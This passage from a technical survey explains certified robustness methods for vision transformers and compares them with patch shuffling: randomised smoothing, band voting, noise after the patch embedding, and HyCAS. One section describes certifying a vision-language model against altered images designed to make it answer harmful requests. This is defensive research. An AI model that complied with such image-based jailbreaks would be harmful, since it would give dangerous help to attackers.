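Dropping 10% of patches at random does not create independent subproblems, because two random draws share about 90% of the patches that each one keeps. A perturbation that works on one draw therefore has most of its pixels in place for the other. Using separate halves of the image would remove the overlap but reduce accuracy. DeiT-B's accuracy fell by about six points when Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the patches, and it would probably fall further with only a quarter of them visible.

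## Robustness guarantees built on random inputs

Randomised smoothing puts a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy, whereas attack experiments can only put an upper limit on it. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the winner. In recent work on ImageNet, a smoothed vision transformer had a guaranteed accuracy of 64.4% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. That length is far smaller than the usual budget of 8/255 per colour value allows, and the certification used 10,000 noisy copies per image. Patch permutation has no guarantee of this kind, and the reasoning behind the theorem cannot provide one.

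### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the theorem that later work builds on. Let *f* be any classifier. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* gives most often when every colour value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

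Suppose that the leading class wins at least a share *p*_A of the votes and every other class at most *p*_B. Then *g* returns the same class for every altered image within the Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In practice, evaluators set *p*_B to 1 − *p*_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A).

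The proof rests on overlap. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds still overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its leading class keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

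This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

For example, let σ = 0.5, and suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph receive the label "cat". The true share may be slightly lower than 90%, so the evaluator uses 89.7%, a lower confidence limit with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63. If 90 of only 100 copies receive that label, the confidence limit drops to about 77.5% and the radius to 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 here.

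These are small distances. An attacker who changes all 150,528 colour values of an image by 8/255 makes a change of length 12.2. A change of length 0.63, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by only 0.4 steps on the 0–255 scale. The guarantee is more useful against concentrated changes, since a change of length 1 can move ten colour values by about 80 steps each.

### What the guarantee covers

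The theorem covers every change shorter than *R*, however the attacker finds it. It holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise level and averages gradients over many draws.

The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier *g*, which is a fixed function of the image. Random sampling only estimates this average, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. A single noisy copy of the example photograph still gets a wrong label 10% of the time, and that could rise to almost 50% for an altered image near the edge of the radius. The theorem therefore does not protect a defence that makes one random pass per prediction. The draws must also be fresh, since an attacker who knew them could search for an image on which they give a misleading estimate of the average.

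A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. An attacker may also be able to make the system decline to answer by pushing the vote close to a tie.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

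Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images and obtained these results:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. Many later systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, so the classifier receives a nearly clean image.

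Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used this approach with BEiT, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. To avoid using a single noise level for all images, they added a second smoothed model that first chooses the level for each image. The certificate remains valid as long as an attacker cannot change that choice, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. The table compares certified accuracy for their system, for fixed noise and for Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise.

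| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing gives reasonable results at both small and large radii with one system, but it is not the best method at any radius in the table. Sun and colleagues stress its gains over Multiscale, which appear at the three middle radii, where the simpler model with a fixed σ = 0.5 does better than both. That model's certified accuracy drops to zero at radius 2 because 10,000 copies with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.6.

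In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported a higher certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5, also with a diffusion denoiser. Much of the gain over the 49% reported in 2019 probably comes from stronger classifiers and denoisers, since the theorem has not changed.

### Votes from narrow bands

Gaussian smoothing gives little protection against an adversarial patch, because strong changes to one square exceed the certified radius. In 2022, Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used a different kind of vote. Their system classifies an image as follows:

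1. It makes 224 copies of a 224 by 224 image, each showing only one vertical band of width *b*. The bands start at every possible column and wrap around the edge.
2. It classifies each copy separately.
3. It returns the class with the most votes.

An adversarial patch of width *m* can affect only the bands that overlap it. A band overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere from *b* − 1 columns before the patch's left edge to the patch's last column, so the number of affected bands is at most

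$$\Delta = m + b - 1 .$$

Each affected band can switch its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. An attack that affects at most Δ bands therefore cannot change the prediction if the lead exceeds 2Δ.

With a 32-pixel adversarial patch and 19-pixel bands, Δ is 50 and the lead must exceed 100 votes. If the model gives 160 votes to "cat" and 40 to "dog", the attacker can at worst change the count to 110 to 90, and "cat" still wins. If the original count is 140 to 60, the attacker may be able to change it to 90 to 110.

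The system uses every band and draws no random numbers, so its certificate has no chance of error. Its protection comes from basing each vote on only a small part of the image. Gao and colleagues' proposal to divide a task into separate subproblems relies on the same idea, although neighbouring bands in this system overlap.

Transformers suit this method because they can leave out the masked tokens. The model adds positional embeddings, then deletes every token that lies completely outside the band. A 19-pixel band usually touches two of the 14 columns of patches, which leaves 28 of the 196 tokens. The 224 short passes therefore take about as much compute as 32 full ones. The measured slowdown was similar, with ViT-B taking 33 times as long with the defence as without it. A ResNet-50, which has to process the black areas too, took 223 times as long.

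The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the time needed for 1,024 images. The certified figures are for adversarial patches that cover 2% of the image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | – | 0.67 s |
| ResNet-50, 19-pixel bands | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-B, undefended | 81.8% | – | 0.95 s |
| ViT-B, 19-pixel bands | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
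| ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth 19-pixel band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

Wider bands raised clean accuracy by almost four points and hardly changed certified accuracy. Each band shows more of the object, which seems to make up for a patch being able to reach more bands. Using only every tenth band made the system ten times faster and lowered both accuracies by little more than a point.

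The certificate covers any patch of that size in any position, but not a faint perturbation over the whole image, which would alter all 224 bands.

### Noise after the patch embedding

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, put the noise inside the transformer. They adapted PixelDP, an older method that borrows its mathematics from data protection. A random computation *M* is differentially private if a small change from *x* to *x*′ can hardly change the probability of any set of outputs *T*:

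$$P\big(M(x)\in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(x')\in T\big)+\delta .$$

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee, not a perturbation budget and a perturbation. The guarantee also holds for anything the network computes from *M*'s output, so a prediction is certain to be stable if the leading class is far enough ahead on average.

To prove the inequality, the defender must know how much a change in the pixels can change the values that receive the noise. Yan and colleagues add the noise directly after the patch embedding, which is a single matrix multiplication. After every training step, they rescale the matrix so that a change in the pixels never produces a larger change in the tokens.

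When they added the noise after the first attention block, accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they used. Training had made the model tolerant of the noise, but they could not certify its robustness, because self-attention has no general limit on how strongly it can amplify a change. Defences such as ReiT and attention perturbation also put their randomness inside the attention layers, so they would face the same obstacle.

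The original PixelDP rule for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, shrank the transformer's patch embedding so much that the image signal was only about 4% as strong as the noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 28.9% at the lowest noise level. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited instead, accuracy rose to 85.5%. Yan and colleagues then derived a certificate for this version.

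Their models were small transformers for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each certificate used 300 noisy runs. An undefended model was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. With Laplace noise, certified accuracy was 77.2% at radius 0, 69.1% at 0.02 and 64.3% at 0.03. A radius of 0.03 is tiny, equal to changing every colour value by about 0.14 steps on the 0–255 scale. On ImageNet, they report accuracy under noise but no certified accuracy.

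Ordinary smoothing did better in their own comparison. They trained the same transformer with Gaussian noise on the pixels, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.6%, close to the Laplace model's 81.1%. At radius 0.05, certified accuracy was 75.8% for pixel noise and 51.7% for noise after the embedding. Much of the gap arises because the differential-privacy rule is looser than the rule of Cohen and colleagues. If all the other votes go to one rival, the leading class needs about 76% of the votes to be certified at this radius under the differential-privacy rule, but only 58% under Cohen's.

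Certificates can also understate robustness. Yan and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with adversarial training and could not certify any CIFAR-10 image at radius 0.2, yet the model was 41.5% accurate under AutoAttack with changes of length 0.5. Adversarial training without noise provided no certificate, but it reached 52.3% under the same attack and had nine points higher clean accuracy.

One failed training run shows why certified accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy. The model gave the same answer for every SVHN image and was right 19.6% of the time. No attack can change its output, so its certified accuracy is 19.6% at every radius.

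### Attention noise in a convolutional network

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, describe a defence called HyCAS, which is a modified ResNet, although its name suggests a transformer. Its "attention" consists of random masks that weight locations and channels in the convolutional network, with no patch tokens or self-attention between them. The results therefore provide little evidence about vision transformers.

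HyCAS combines Gaussian smoothing with a second certificate, based on a limit on how fast the class scores can change. If a change to the image moves the scores by at most twice the length of that change, the prediction stays the same for any change shorter than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores.

On ImageNet, HyCAS reached a certified accuracy of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1. Dhar and colleagues report that it outperformed all the methods they compared, but they left out smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, which reached 64.4% and 52.4% with BEiT. Their figures for plain smoothing also seem to be in the wrong columns. For σ = 0.25, they list 48.7% at radius 0.25 and 0% at radius 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5. The same shift occurs for σ = 0.5, so the improvement over plain smoothing is smaller than it looks.

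The second certificate is also doubtful. Its proof assumes that the random masks do not depend on the image, but the appendix describes masks computed from the image's features with noise added. Some of the results depend on this certificate. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, smoothing alone cannot certify a radius above 0.95, yet HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 40.7% at radius 1.

### Smoothing a vision-language model

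A vision-language model produces text, so two noisy copies of an image rarely lead to exactly the same output. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solved this by sorting the answers into classes before counting votes. They tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests, such as instructions for a bank robbery, each paired with an image that an attacker might alter to make the model comply. A second language model, Gemma 2, classified each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the theorem gives a radius within which no change to the image can reverse the majority.

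The judge can make mistakes. If it mislabels a share *e* of the answers in either direction and finds that a share *q* are harmless, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e} .$$

With *q* = 90% and *e* = 5%, the true share *p* is 94.4%. Whenever *q* is above one half, *p* is at least as large, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that *q* is a safe estimate even if the error rate is unknown. This holds only if both kinds of error are equally common. A judge that misses 20% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one would label 60% of answers harmless when the true share is 50%.

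Seferis and colleagues also studied how many samples a useful certificate needs. The average radius with 100 noisy images was about half that with 10,000. On four A100 graphics cards, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a normal answer. They could not certify a harmless response to one request because the model mostly complied with the request under noise.

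The guarantee applies to one image and one fixed request, so it does not hold if an attacker rewords the request. It also covers only the majority verdict, and an individual answer may still be harmful.

### The price compared with shuffling

In tests by Gu and colleagues, patch permutation did not lower ViT-small's clean accuracy and needed one forward pass per prediction. Certified defences reduce clean accuracy much more and need many more forward passes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy for an undefended large BEiT model, about 14 points above the smoothed version. The table compares the ImageNet results.

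| Defence | Clean accuracy without and with it | Computation | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch permutation, ViT-small | 81.4%, 81.4% | 1 pass | None |
| Band votes, ViT-B | 81.8%, 69.3% | 33 times the normal time | 38.3% for patches covering 2% of the image |
| Every tenth band, ViT-B | 81.8%, 68.3% | 3.4 times the normal time | 36.9% for the same patches |
| Gaussian smoothing, BEiT | 88.6%, 74.4% | 10,000 passes to certify | 64.4% at radius 0.5 |

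A smoothed model needs thousands of passes to calculate a radius, but far fewer to make a prediction. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies for a prediction, which took 0.15 seconds per image instead of 110 seconds. Their ResNet-50 was then 65% accurate with σ = 0.25 and declined to answer 12% of the time. Prediction still takes 100 times as many passes as shuffling, and BEiT also needs a 552-million-parameter denoiser to process each copy.

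### Why shuffling alone gives no certificate

Gu and colleagues prove no guarantee for patch permutation, and none of the certificates described above covers it. Adding a majority vote would not be enough to provide one. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out the general form of a smoothing guarantee. Such a guarantee requires a measure of distance between the random inputs produced from two different inputs, and a proof that the majority cannot change while that distance stays below a limit set by the vote.

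Robustness guarantees built on random inputs require the original and altered images to have randomised copies in common. Gaussian noise meets this requirement because any noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the altered one, with nearly the same probability if the alteration is small. Shuffling patches generally does not, because it leaves their pixels unchanged. Unless the altered image is a rearrangement of the original, the two have no shuffled version in common, however small the alteration. A classifier could therefore answer "cat" for every arrangement of the original and "dog" for every arrangement of the altered image, so even a unanimous vote on the original would not guarantee the same prediction for the altered image.

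Patch dropping can hide an altered patch, so a vote over many random draws could in principle certify robustness to it. If the attacker controls one token and the defence drops each token with probability *q*, the token influences a fraction 1 − *q* of the votes. By the same reasoning as for the bands, the lead must exceed 2(1 − *q*) of all votes. At the 10% drop rate that Gu and colleagues tested, the lead would need to exceed 180%, which is impossible. At 90%, it would need to exceed 20%, but the model would see only a tenth of the image in each draw.

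A certificate for permutation would therefore have to use a property of the transformer itself. One option is to prove a limit on how fast the average margin over all arrangements can change as the pixels change. Dividing the average margin by this limit would give a radius. For shuffling to improve the guarantee, the limit would have to be lower for the average than for a single arrangement. Another option is to prove that no perturbation within the budget can fool enough arrangements at once to overturn the vote. This would be hard to show if most perturbations that fool one arrangement also fool the others.

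A defender can certify a shuffled transformer by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels and taking a vote over the resulting predictions, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base classifier to be random. But the guarantee comes from the noise, and shuffling can affect it only by changing the vote shares. If shuffling lowers the leading class's share from 90% to 88% with noise of σ = 0.5, the certified radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.59.
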